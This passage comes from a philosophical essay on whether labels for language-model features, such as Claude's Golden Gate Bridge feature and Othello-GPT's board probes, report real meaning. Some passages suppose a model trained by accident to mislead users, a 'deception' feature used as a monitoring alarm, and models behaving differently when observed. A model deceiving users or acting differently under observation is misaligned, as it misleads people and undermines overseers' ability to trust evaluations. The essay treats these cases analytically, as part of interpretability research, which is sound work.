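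The change of labels is also some of the best evidence that labels can report meaning. Researchers began with the categories a person looking at the board would use, but a different set fit the model's activations much better. The correction was fairly modest, because anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two sets. The earlier researchers were right that the model stores the board, and Nanda and colleagues corrected an assumption about how it does so.

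The probes show only that the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, Nanda and colleagues steered the model partway through a game by adding the "mine" direction for a square that held one of the opponent's discs. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the edit, the model was still predicting moves for the real board and made 2.72 errors on average. The edit reduced this to 0.10. Making an occupied square "empty" reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

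The board only partly explains how the model finds legal moves. Late in the game, the correct moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suspect that the model also has simpler methods for the endgame, when most squares are full and an empty one is more likely to be a legal move. But editing the board still worked in endgames, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model seems to use the board alongside any shortcuts.

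These experiments also show what an error would look like, because editing a square makes the model predict moves that are wrong for the real game. Harding's test would instead start with an illegal prediction that the model made without interference. Researchers would correct the square responsible and see whether the prediction became legal. A version of the model that Li and colleagues trained on human championship games would suit this test, because 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal.

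The network started with random weights, and training rewarded it only for predicting moves. The board determines which moves are legal, and the trained model uses its board directions to predict them. We can infer that training selected those directions because they carry information about the board, and Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that carrying this information is their function. That seems right to me, and it is a counterexample to the claim that content always requires an interpreter.

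The Othello result is harder to extend to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. A computer generated the 20 million training games by choosing legal moves at random, so the "world" in this experiment was an abstract state that anyone who knows the rules can work out from the list of moves. No text determines the state of a steel bridge in that way. Coelho Mollo and Millière themselves stress that games have fixed pieces and strict rules, while ordinary text is much messier.

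Goldstein and Levinstein draw broader conclusions from the same experiments in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They take five conditions from rival theories of representation: a model's states must carry information, affect its behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and come from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, though they leave open whether models have beliefs and desires. Using several theories makes the conclusion less dependent on any one of them. But some of their evidence comes from Othello-GPT and some from other models' handling of colours and directions, so it doesn't show that any particular feature meets all five.

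Beckmann and Queloz, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), treat features as concepts and use Othello-GPT as evidence that a model can also track an external state. The bridge feature is a natural candidate for a concept because it responds to many languages, but whether it is one depends on the same conditions.

### Content from structure

A map of San Francisco represents the city partly because distances on the paper correspond to distances on the ground. A model's features might likewise represent things in the world if the relations among the features match the relations among those things. This match would be a source of content separate from each feature's training history.

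Williams, in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025), argues that a match of this kind gives features meaning only if it helps explain why the system succeeds at a task. Matches are easy to find, and cracks in a pavement might happen to resemble a street plan without being a map of anything. A walker who gets to the right street by following a map is using the correspondence between the map and the streets, and would get lost if someone redrew the map.

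Williams takes seriously the possibility that models trained on text represent real things in this way. The main obstacle is that their tasks seem to involve only text. If a model's task is to predict words, a match with patterns in language might explain its success just as well as a match with the city.

The features closest in direction to the bridge feature include those for Alcatraz and the 1906 earthquake. These features seem to be arranged by topic rather than location, since an earthquake belongs in a history of San Francisco but not on a street map. To show that the model uses this arrangement, researchers would have to change the relations between such features and predict which answers would go wrong. Othello-GPT is again the clearer case, because when researchers edit its representation of one square, its predictions change to match the moves that are now legal elsewhere on the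 board.

### Whether training selects for facts or for beliefs

The most direct challenge comes from *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML. The paper accepts the teleosemantic conditions but denies that language models meet them in the way Coelho Mollo and Millière suppose. It argues that features in a pre-trained model represent co-occurrence statistics (patterns in which words appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects these features towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of answers.

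For example, the Golden Gate Bridge's official colour is International Orange, but suppose that most raters think it is simply red. They would reward answers that call it red, and training would favour whatever internal state led to those answers. That state would match the raters' beliefs better than it matched the bridge's colour. When the raters' beliefs are correct, they would give the same ratings whether the state tracked their beliefs or the facts, so the history of selection doesn't seem to favour tracking the facts.

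Othello-GPT is a fairly good answer to the part of the objection about co-occurrence. The model was trained only on lists of moves, but it uses the state of the board to predict them. If that state also counts as a statistic about moves, then representing statistics doesn't rule out representing a board. The objection has more force for ordinary text, because nobody has an equally precise account of what underlies the patterns there.

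The part about beliefs is harder to answer. A defender can reply that people's beliefs about the bridge are mostly true, and true because of the bridge. The beliefs would then be a link to the bridge, as reflected light is a link between a dog and a brain cell that responds to dogs. Few people conclude that the cell represents only light. But the comparison fails when raters are wrong, because training then rewards agreement with them over the truth, and light has no similar effect. I think the objection succeeds for states shaped only by ratings on topics where raters are often mistaken.

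It is weaker where success depends on what actually happens. In their summary of the debate, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models trained on images, language and records of movement together. Some of these models' internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully, and a rater's opinion can't make an action succeed.

Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to using teleosemantics for language models at all. The theory became credible by explaining animals without language, which evolution selected for success at things like feeding and fleeing, whereas developers select language models for producing adequate language. Cojocariu therefore thinks that a model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) likewise describes models as having access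 to truths about the world only through the people behind their training, who can easily distort those truths.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that models depend on people in this way. They think borrowing explains how a state came to have content but doesn't settle whether it has any. Someone who learned about uranium only from a teacher can still have thoughts about uranium. The comparison is imperfect, because that person has encountered many other things, while a model trained only on text has encountered only text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this complete dependence a substantial difference from the biological case. It weakens the analogy with testimony, but I don't think it shows that content can't pass from people to a model.

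Wojciech Kryszak raises a different problem in a comment on their summary. Engineers tune simple controllers, such as those that keep an oven at a steady temperature, until their internal states guide them well. If tuning a language model gives its states content, tuning a controller should do the same. A supporter of teleosemantics can accept this, since the content would be very simple. But people judge success in both cases, which makes it harder to tell whether a function comes from training or from what designers and users want.

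### How the Golden Gate Bridge feature measures up

The feature clearly meets the condition on information, because it responds strongly to text about the bridge in many languages, and even to a photograph of it. This correlation doesn't establish whether the information is about the bridge itself or about what people write about it.

The model plausibly uses the information, but the steering experiment tests something slightly different. When Templeton and colleagues turned the feature up, the model talked about the bridge, so later layers evidently respond to this direction. Harding's test would instead involve removing the feature's contribution on a passage about the bridge, leaving other information alone, and checking whether the model got worse at continuing the passage. The experiment on the "code error" feature came closer, because the researchers also turned that feature down on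 code that contained a bug, and this changed the model's output.

The steering experiment does not test the condition on error. Researchers could test it with a passage about the 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon, a red suspension bridge that resembles the Golden Gate Bridge. Suppose the feature became active on the passage and the model went on to mention San Francisco Bay. They could then set the feature to zero and see whether the model wrote about Lisbon instead. If it did, the activity was an error by the standard of the model's own task, and "Golden Gate Bridge" would look like a good label. If the continuation got worse, the feature was probably helping the model with the passage, and the label would be too narrow.

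Training plausibly selected the feature for carrying some information, since a state that distinguishes this bridge from others should help a model predict the next word of a travel guide or a local news story. It is much less clear that training selected it for carrying information about the bridge. Travel guides and news stories are not a closed domain like Othello, so the argument from pre-training applies only weakly. The argument from fine-tuning applies only if people rated answers about the bridge for accuracy and their ratings affected this feature.

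Researchers with access to the model's earlier versions could investigate this by looking for the direction before and after fine-tuning, and checking at each stage whether removing it led to more false statements about the bridge. A marked change during fine-tuning would be evidence that training for accuracy had given the feature a new function. The researchers would also have to show that the direction belongs to the model and isn't a product of the sparse autoencoder, because training can only have selected the feature if it was part of the model.

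## The view that human purposes give features their meaning

People build chatbots for a purpose, as they do ovens and fuel gauges, whereas animals such as frogs have no builder. Some philosophers therefore think that features get their content from what people want the model to do, rather than from how training shaped it. On this view, people confer content on features, but they need not be the people who write the labels.

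Williams (2026) applies the idea directly to a model's internal states in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*. An etiological function is one that a thing has because of its history, and metasemantics studies what gives things their meaning. Williams accepts the teleosemantic view that a state represents whatever it has the function of carrying information about, but disagrees about where that function comes from.

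### What the whole system is for

Williams starts with the whole AI system, which has a *deployment function* to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, answering them is the chatbot's function, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token.

This helps with the raters who think the Golden Gate Bridge is red. Their ratings may favour the answer "red", but the company and its customers want the bridge's actual colour, so by their standard the answer is wrong, and the state that produced it may be wrong too. Someone using the same model to predict what most people would say would count the answer as correct.

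*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* makes a similar argument about outputs. A father and son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and their bank sends it an automatic message offering "SAMUEL" the chance to shop for a car. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind. The name still refers to one of them, because that man meant himself when he filled out the bank's form, and the bank's staff and programmers set up the system to preserve that reference. Similarly, when a working thermostat displays "70.3 F", the display is true because its makers designed it to show the temperature. The essay concludes that a chatbot's names can refer because its designers intended it to produce true sentences and succeeded in making it do so.

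The essay replies to the philosopher Steffen Koch, who thinks that chatbots borrow reference from the people who wrote their training text. Koch relies on Saul Kripke's account of names, in which someone who wrongly believes that Einstein invented the atomic bomb can still refer to Einstein because the name reached them through a chain of earlier speakers. People continue such a chain by intending to use the name as others do, and Koch thinks a language model's design can continue it too. The essay objects that training treats the text only as data about which words follow which, as someone might count uses of "and" in philosophy books without caring what the books say. That conclusion doesn't seem to follow, since Othello-GPT also learned only from sequences and came to track the board. But the argument from designers' intentions doesn't depend on this objection.

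Replacing an intention with a design, as Koch does, is an example of a more general strategy that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever pursued in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021). They begin with externalist theories, according to which the content of people's words and thoughts depends partly on things outside their heads, such as Kripke's chains. They then remove the details specific to humans and look for more abstract versions that an AI system could satisfy. One of their examples is a program that rates loan applicants as "high risk".

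Even if the program's content is derived, so that "high risk" is about credit risk only because of the people around the program, someone still has to explain which facts about those people make it about credit risk and not, say, low income. The book concentrates on outputs and leaves internal states for later. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever consider a more radical possibility, that AI systems have alien contents and need a fundamentally different theory. If so, even a feature with a definite content might have no accurate label in English.

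### Parts that nobody designed

An engineer who puts a strip of metal in a thermostat knows what the strip is for. A bridge feature in Claude emerged during training, without anyone putting it there for a purpose. In *Do opaque algorithms have functions?* (2024), Hurshman concludes that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions that derive from intentions. As Williams describes the argument, such functions would require engineers to have beliefs about what the components do, and engineers have no such beliefs.

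Williams replies that people's intentions can give a component a function indirectly, because anything a component does that contributes to the whole system's purpose counts as a function of that component. Ancient Roman concrete, for example, is unusually durable in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans wanted concrete that would survive the sea, but they could not have conceived of these microscopic structures. Williams contends that forming the plates was still the minerals' function.

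Suppose a tourist office deploys a chatbot to answer visitors' questions. If the bridge feature helps the chatbot answer correctly by carrying information about the bridge, then carrying that information is the feature's function, and the feature represents the bridge. The tourist office doesn't need to know that the model has features.

The definition may be too broad. If a pebble gets into a pump and happens to hold a worn valve in place, the pump works because of the pebble, but few people would say that this is what the pebble is for. Williams could answer that the minerals, unlike the pebble, came from a recipe that builders used to make lasting concrete. Features would meet the same condition, since they came from training that developers ran to get a useful model. But this answer relies on the system's history, which Williams wants to do without.

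The accounts differ on whether history matters for the network whose random weights happen to match those of a trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that its features represent anything, but on Williams's account they would gain content as soon as someone used the network to answer questions. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* also appeals to purposes but agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about this network, because on its account designers must have used human writing to build the system.

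Williams argues that deployment functions meet three requirements for a theory of content in AI. One is that a function must set a standard that a component can fail to meet. A deployment function does this because it depends on what the system is *supposed* to do, so a part that stops contributing to that is malfunctioning. Philosophers sometimes use "function" more weakly, for whatever a part contributes to something the system does, and in that sense the part would only have changed its role.

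The theory must also allow for misrepresentation. Suppose the bridge feature responds to a question about the similar bridge in Lisbon, and the chatbot quotes the toll in San Francisco. The feature has failed to carry the information it was supposed to, so it misrepresents. Taken literally, though, the definition gives a component a function only when it succeeds. To allow for errors, the definition has to refer to what the component usually contributes.

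Williams accepts that functions from training history satisfy both requirements, but argues they fail the last one, relevance to what interpretability researchers want to explain. Researchers attribute content to internal states in order to predict failures, fix bad behaviour and build models that serve people better. They typically want to know how a component contributes to the tasks people now use the model for, and that contribution may differ from the role training gave the component.

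This fits much of the field, but research on deception is harder to accommodate. Suppose training accidentally rewarded a model for misleading its users, and one of its states helps it do this by tracking what they have failed to notice. Nobody designed, deployed or uses the model to mislead people, so helping it do so gives the state no deployment function. A proponent of the training-history view can say that the state represents what the users have missed, as a researcher investigating the deception would want to. Williams could reply that the state probably also helps with legitimate tasks, such as pointing out a mistake in a user's essay. It may, but it would be odd if the state's content depended on its helping with those tasks.

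### Naming a feature and putting it to use

Labels play no part in Williams's account. If the minerals' function was to form plates, they had that function for many centuries before anyone identified them. A feature can likewise have its function before anyone finds it. People confer its content by designing, deploying or using the model, and someone who later labels the feature either reports that content or gets it wrong.

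This division is harder to maintain once people build a label into a tool. Suppose a safety team finds a feature that is active on passages about lying, labels it "deception", and connects it to an alarm that should sound when the model deceives someone. A user then asks for the plot of a film about con artists. The model gives an accurate summary, but the feature becomes active and sets off the alarm.

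By the team's standard, this is a false alarm, but the feature did its usual job in the chatbot by helping the model write about lying. Miners once took canaries underground because carbon monoxide affects the birds sooner than it affects people. The canary was part of a gas alarm, and its collapse from some other illness was a false alarm. The miners' use of the canary didn't change what its brain states represented.

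The alarm can also keep its meaning when the feature changes. If it raises too many false alarms, the team might switch to a different feature, and the alarm would still be for detecting deception. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance* describes how an instrument's compensatory mechanisms keep its referent stable, and how that referent then determines what counts as the instrument being broken. Here, the team's corrections, such as replacing the feature, keep the alarm directed at deception.

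The alarm is a system with a purpose, so on Williams's definition the feature could acquire a second function as part of it. But the feature would have to help the alarm by carrying information about the model's own deception. If it carries information only about the topic of lying, calling it "deception" won't give it that function. If the feature does help, it gets the function from its use in the alarm, and the team could have connected it without naming it. The label matters more if it is the only specification anyone has. If operators see only the word "deception" on a screen and act on it, that word helps set the standard for the alarm.

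Coelho Mollo and Millière raise a related question about AI agents that combine a language model with memory and other tools. They ask whether the content belongs to the model, the whole agent, or some part of the agent. When an alarm only reads a feature, the new content seems to belong to the alarm, because disconnecting the alarm would leave the model's computation unchanged.

The answer is different if the team uses the alarm to train the model. They might adjust the weights until the feature is active only when the model is deceiving someone. The team would then have used the label to guide the training that gave the feature its new function, so even a supporter of the training-history view could agree that naming the feature helped confer its content.

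Steering gives a feature a different kind of purpose. In Golden Gate Claude, the feature stayed at the same high value whatever users wrote, so its activation carried no information about their messages. It still had a purpose, but that purpose was to make the model talk about the bridge rather than to indicate what users had written.

### One feature with two uses

If content comes from use, it would seem to change whenever the use changes. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) gives the example of the bent metal strip in a simple thermostat. The strip's function is to measure temperature because someone put it there for that purpose, and it would seem to lose that function if people used the thermostat for something else. The paper concludes that the strip is a representation *for us*, which is close to Searle's view that such properties depend on an observer.

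A feature's content would often stay the same, though, if people used the model for something else. If the tourist office switched its chatbot from answering questions to writing brochures, the bridge feature would probably still help by carrying information about the bridge. Its content would change only if the new task needed different information from it. It also wouldn't depend on the labeller's choice, because labellers can be wrong about what people use a model for and about what a feature contributes.

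But on this view, some changes of use would alter a feature's meaning. Suppose a film archive uses the same model to find scripts set in San Francisco. The bridge feature's weak response to Alcatraz is noise in the tourist office's chatbot, but it helps the archive. If both organisations use the model at once, the feature seems to have two contents.

When a hiker uses a barometer to measure altitude, its needle has two contents, pressure and altitude, and each has its own standard of error. The method works because air pressure falls with height. If a storm lowers the pressure by 10 hectopascals near sea level, the needle still shows the correct pressure, but the altitude it shows is more than 80 metres too high.

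A supporter of deployment functions can therefore accept that one feature has two contents. The drawback is that nobody could work out a feature's content by studying the model alone, because they would also need to know who was using the model and why. A popular chatbot has users with very different purposes, from homework to fraud. Williams's definition counts design, deployment and use alike, and doesn't rank them when they conflict.

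Purposes may also leave a component's content less precise than its label. *Making AI Intelligible* describes Jerry Fodor's complaint that if all and only flies were small, dark flying things, a biological function could not distinguish detecting flies from detecting small, dark flying things. An engineer can intend a device to detect flies, but the tourist office has no intentions about the bridge feature, which gets its function from what it contributes. "The Golden Gate Bridge" and "the bridge from San Francisco to Marin County" describe that contribution equally well, so the office's purposes don't determine which label is better.

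## The view that labels are a useful description and nothing deeper

If people's purposes don't determine which of two labels for a feature is better, perhaps nothing does, and perhaps that doesn't matter. Some philosophers think a label can be a good description without stating a meaning contained in the feature. Some of them think a theory can fully describe how a feature works without mentioning what it means, and that the label is a convenient addition. Others, called interpretationists, think there are facts about what a system thinks, but that these are facts about which interpretation fits the whole system best.

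### Content as a gloss

In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, the philosopher Frances Egan makes three claims about states of the mind and brain:

1. Treating a state as a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and the thing it represents.
2. A state's content is not essential to it. The same kind of state could have had a different content, or none.
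3. People always attribute content for practical reasons, as a way of describing facts about the state that do not themselves involve meaning.

Egan calls such an attribution a gloss, by which she means an informal characterisation. She doesn't think that everything about a representation is informal, though. In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, she takes the example of a machine that adds. Its physical states p₁ and p₂ cause it to go into state p₃, and two mappings turn this into a sum:

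$$p_1, p_2 \xrightarrow{f_R} s_1, s_2 \xrightarrow{f_I} 2, 3 \qquad\qquad p_3 \xrightarrow{f_R} s_3 \xrightarrow{f_I} 5$$

The realization function, f<sub>R</sub>, groups physical states into the symbols the machine computes with. These symbols are the vehicles, and Egan thinks they are as real as genes. The interpretation function, f<sub>I</sub>, assigns contents to the vehicles. Egan keeps the mathematical description in the theory because it captures how the machine's states cause one another. The gloss covers contents such as edges, flies and bridges.

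Suppose everyone forgot the label "Golden Gate Bridge" and knew the feature only as number 31,164,353. The encoder would compute the same readings, and clamping the feature would still make Claude talk about the bridge. Researchers could still record that the readings are high on text about the bridge in English, Greek and Korean, since Egan counts reliable correlations with the environment as part of the theory. But nobody could call the feature's weak response to Alcatraz a mistake, because on Egan's account a state is accurate or mistaken only relative to a gloss.

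The choice of gloss depends on what someone wants to explain. When a fly passes a frog, the frog enters an internal state and its tongue shoots out. That state correlates with flies, frog food and small dark moving things. Egan would expect a theorist to choose "fly" when explaining the frog's place in its environment, and "small dark moving thing" when explaining how its visual system works. Similarly, two researchers could label the same feature differently without disagreeing. One studying how Claude sorts its input might choose "text about the Golden Gate Bridge", while one studying how Claude answers tourists might prefer "the Golden Gate Bridge".

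This view differs from Searle's, because he thinks that even computation depends on an observer. A researcher who offers a label only as a useful description also doesn't project meaning onto the feature, because they don't claim that the feature has that meaning independently of anyone's purposes.

### Whether theories can do without the gloss

William Bechtel, a philosopher of neuroscience, objects that scientists do try to find out what representations represent. For example, neuroscientists discovered cells in the rat's hippocampus that fire when the rat is in a particular place, and say the cells represent that place. Egan replies that the achievement was finding out what the cells respond to and how they help control the rat's behaviour, and that saying they "represent" a place adds nothing of theoretical significance.

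Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, argue that scientists couldn't have found the vehicles without assigning contents first. The brain is full of signals, and nothing marks which ones are vehicles. Experimenters pick a variable, such as the start of a cue, look for activity that correlates with it, and provisionally treat that activity as representing it. They then revise the content and the vehicle together, and may decide that the vehicle is a population of cells instead of a single cell. Mace and Roskies conclude that content belongs in the theory. They suspect that Egan will have to either become a realist about content or extend her pragmatism to vehicles. Ramsey (2021), in *Defending Representation Realism*, likewise argues that views like Egan's misdescribe scientific practice, or else collapse into realism or the denial of representations.

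In *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan answers that the experimental variable is one of the objective facts that constrain which content a theorist may assign, not the content itself, and that the variable's correlation with the vehicle is part of the theory. She accepts that a provisional label can guide a search, but thinks it doesn't follow that the content is essential to whatever the search finds.

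Interpretability research has examples on both sides. The switch from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" in the Othello-GPT probes closely resembles the process Mace and Roskies describe. A sparse autoencoder produces its directions before anyone has suggested what they represent, which supports Egan's view if the directions are part of how the model works. Even so, researchers use sparse autoencoders partly because many of the resulting features are easy to label.

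Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, makes what may be a more damaging objection. Our inability to say exactly what a toad's neurons represent doesn't show that they represent nothing, or that what they represent depends on the theorist's interests. How the mechanism works, and in what environment, may rule out most candidates. Othello-GPT supports this objection, because its training gives a reason to think its directions have the function of representing certain board states, whatever a researcher wants to explain. Egan could reply that a history of selection is only one of the relations a theorist might care about. That seems right, but the directions would still have that function even if a theorist wanted to explain something else about them.

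Mazviita Chirimuuta accepts Egan's account of how scientists talk but worries about what it implies for everyone else. In *A "Left Sellarsian" Response to a "Right Sellarsian" Proposal*, she borrows the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's distinction between the space of causes, where science works, and the space of reasons, where people justify what they say and do. If scientific explanations may mention only causes, they will never mention meaning, so its absence from them doesn't show that meaning is unreal. In *Author's Reply to Mazviita Chirimuuta*, Egan denies that anyone has to choose between causes and reasons. In ordinary life we explain people's behaviour by its causes and also judge whether it is rational, and she thinks the two are hard to separate.

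Chirimuuta's point means that a complete list of a feature's activations and steering effects wouldn't show that the feature lacks meaning. But it gives little reason to think the feature has any, because nobody asks a direction in activation space to justify its reading the way people ask one another to justify their beliefs about the bridge.

### Patterns that nobody has to notice

Egan says her account is not a form of interpretationism. The two differ largely in where they start. Egan starts with a vehicle and treats its content as an aid to explanation, while interpretationists start with the whole system, and many of them think the system really has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation attributes to it.

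Dennett's version relies on the idea of a pattern. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) describes a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots. Along each row, ten black dots alternate with ten white ones, but random noise has changed some of the dots. Sending the picture as a list of all 900 dots takes 900 bits. If only nine dots are wrong, sending the rule and the positions of the exceptions takes fewer bits. Ten bits are enough to pick out any of the 900 dots, because they allow 1,024 combinations, so the nine exceptions take 90 bits and the rule adds a little more. For Dennett, a pattern is real if a description shorter than the full list exists, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

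He applies this to minds using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to one simple rule. In principle, someone could arrange trillions of these cells into a computer that plays chess. An observer who knew only the rule could predict every cell, but would need an enormous calculation to do it. If they instead treated the arrangement as a chess player trying to win, they could often guess its next move in moments. Dennett calls this the intentional stance, which means predicting what a system will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. These predictions are sometimes wrong, but they take far less calculation.

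No single cell in the grid wants to win. Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity, which are useful for predicting how objects move but are not parts of them. A ring's centre of gravity is in the hole, so cutting the ring open won't reveal it. If Claude's beliefs are like this, researchers may find features that help explain them without finding one that is itself a belief. Failing to find one wouldn't show that Claude has no beliefs.

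*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best available way to explain how language models behave. One commenter replies that models still have shocking gaps in their understanding, such as when they make things up, and that the stance stops being useful there. Dennett's account allows for such gaps, because a pattern can be real and noisy, but an interpretation simplifies less with each exception the interpreter has to list.

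### Interpreting the whole before the parts

Dennett took the idea of interpreting a system from scratch partly from Donald Davidson, who named it radical interpretation. Lewis gave the problem its best-known form in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what each of his parts would do in other circumstances, but nothing about what Karl thinks or means. The task is to work out Karl's beliefs, desires and the meanings of his sentences from those facts.

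Lewis's solution has to satisfy several constraints. One is charity, which requires an interpreter to credit Karl with roughly the beliefs and desires the interpreter would have had with Karl's life and evidence. Another is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If Karl raises his arm, the interpretation should include beliefs and desires that make raising it sensible.

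These constraints apply to Karl and not to his nerve cells, since a nerve cell has no evidence to weigh and no reasons for firing. Lewis treats language similarly, in that an interpretation first assigns truth conditions to whole sentences, and a word then gets whatever meaning helps to produce those truth conditions. By analogy, a feature could have content because of what it contributes to the whole model's attitudes. If, on the best interpretation, Claude believed that the bridge was in California, and the bridge feature helped to explain this belief, "Golden Gate Bridge" might be a good label.

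None of this requires an actual interpreter. Lewis writes that the all-knowing interpreter is only a way of dramatising the problem, and that his real question is "how do the facts determine these facts?" *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter* defends this view with the example of creatures that see ultraviolet light, which could have beliefs about ultraviolet colours even if human interpreters couldn't see them. An interpreter's interests shouldn't determine the correct interpretation either, because the correct interpretation of a lion depends on what the lion cares about. This view also avoids the regress that arises if all meaning comes from interpreters, because no one's thoughts have to supply the content.

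So an interpretationist can say that a label reports a feature's content, even though having that content is a matter of fitting an interpretation of the model. The label is wrong if a better interpretation would give the feature a different role.

But there may be no single best interpretation. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which describe the same temperatures with different numbers. Dennett thinks rival interpretations can also disagree about what someone will do. Two people who interpret a woman differently might sometimes make opposite predictions about her, yet both predict her well over the long run. Dennett holds that there might then be no further fact about which of them had described her real beliefs.

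### From a concept to a belief

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects radical interpretation with research on features. He distinguishes conceptual interpretability, which tries to find the concepts a system uses, from propositional interpretability, which tries to find what it believes, wants or supposes. He regards sparse autoencoders as an impressive potential method for finding concepts, and the Golden Gate Bridge feature as one of the better-known candidates.

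Chalmers doesn't think every feature with a good label is a concept. Anthropic's researchers found a feature that is active when the model flatters people and labelled it sycophancy. But a person can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, so the feature may correspond to something more like a character trait. Another feature, for unsafe code, might correspond to a whole proposition, *this code is unsafe*. Chalmers also finds it somewhat questionable to rely on Claude's own judgements when interpreting Claude's features.

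A concept is not yet a proposition, which can be true or false. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Representing a proposition is also different from believing it. A model might represent that an earthquake has happened because it believes this, wants it, or is supposing it at a user's request.

Researchers have made some progress on combining concepts. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who trained one probe to find names in a model's activations and another to find countries. A third probe matched each name to a country, which let the researchers see that the model had represented Greg as living in Italy. The method covers only a few kinds of statement in artificial settings. Chalmers would eventually like a "thought log" of everything important that a system believes or wants. For a chess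 program, it might record the goal of winning, an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move.

Chalmers adapts Lewis's problem to get from activations to such a log. The task is to solve for a model's attitudes given its weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and the relevant facts about its environment. This requires a theory that connects these facts to attitudes, and Chalmers says no complete one exists. Interpretationism is one candidate among several, and he expects a good theory to use both the information a state carries and the way the system uses it. He also allows for attitudes in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind, so even a thermostat could represent that it is 60 degrees and aim for 70.

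Chalmers grants that we might predict everything a model does from its algorithm, without mentioning beliefs. But he thinks this explanation could be too complicated for people to follow and would leave out why the model acted as it did. Egan would probably count these as good reasons for a gloss.

### Evidence from behaviour

If beliefs belong to the whole system, evidence from one part isn't enough to establish them. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that researchers also have to see how a model behaves in a wide range of situations.

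Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept that a client is innocent while preparing the defence, without believing it. Both states can guide what a person says and be fairly consistent, so a probe that finds a direction for "true" statements may not distinguish them. But a belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. If a model, given the same evidence, treated the Golden Gate Bridge as open when planning a scenic drive but not when planning an ambulance route, that would suggest acceptance rather than belief.

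An experiment that Chalmers describes also shows why one or two tests are not enough. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, which looks like a changed belief, but it did not name the Eiffel Tower when prompted with "Rome has a tower called".

This argument matters more for "deception" than for "Golden Gate Bridge". To deceive someone is to try to make them believe something false, so if the label means that the model is deceiving its user, it attributes an intention to the model. The feature's activity on passages about lying can't show that intention. Researchers would need to know whether the model misleads people when it has something to gain, and stops when it doesn't. But behaviour is limited evidence too, because a model may act differently when it detects that someone is observing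 it, as Friedman and Duede note. That is a good reason to combine evidence from the model's behaviour with evidence from the feature's activity.

### How a gloss can be wrong

Egan requires every gloss to fit the causal facts, so a label can be wrong even if it is only a gloss. Nobody could justify interpreting a system's states as Dow Jones share prices unless the states tracked the stock market. "Dow Jones" would therefore be a bad label for the bridge feature, even if someone hoped to find it useful. A gloss can also fit the facts but be unsuitable for its purpose. "Deception" may be good enough for sorting passages about lying but still be a bad label for a feature used as an alarm. Egan has no further standard for choosing between two glosses that fit the facts and serve their purposes equally well.

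Dennett judges an interpretation by how well it predicts. He remarks that people have got rich by selling the patterns astrologers see, but nobody has by betting on them. An interpretation also fails if its defenders have to keep inventing unlikely stories to save it. Interpretationists can add that a label must fit with everything else the model does, so a label that predicted a feature's activity perfectly could still misdescribe what the model thinks.

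On either account, there may be a right label for the feature that Anthropic's researchers called "transit infrastructure". The feature responds weakly to through-holes for mechanical parts, which that label doesn't predict but "a way through" would. If "a way through" kept predicting the feature's activity better on new text, it would be the better description. If each label did better on some cases, and no combination of the two was worth the extra words, Dennett would say that both patterns were real, and Egan would ask what the researchers wanted the label for.

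## Whether the named units belong to the model

The choice between "transit infrastructure" and "a way through" matters only if the model contains something for the label to describe. The model never uses the sparse autoencoder, which researchers train separately. They choose its size, design and random starting values. If other choices would have produced different features, a label might describe a by-product of the autoencoder rather than a part of the model that could have acquired meaning in training.

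Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call an ideal set of units canonical. Such a set is unique (it has no alternative versions), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). Their experiments suggest that sparse autoencoders don't find one.

### What happens to a label when the dictionary grows

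When researchers train a larger dictionary on the same activations, several narrower features often replace one broad one, which is called feature splitting. Leask and colleagues take an example from earlier work at Anthropic on base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. A small dictionary had one feature for base64, and a larger one had three, for letters in base64 text, digits in base64 text, and base64 text that encodes ordinary characters.

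Suppose someone had labelled the original feature "base64 text". The split wouldn't make that label false, because all three new features are also active on base64 text. The label would have been false if the original feature had turned out to be active on, say, telephone numbers as well. It was only coarse, as "bird" is for a robin, because it left out the distinction between strings that encode readable characters and strings that don't. It would still have predicted fairly well when the feature was active.

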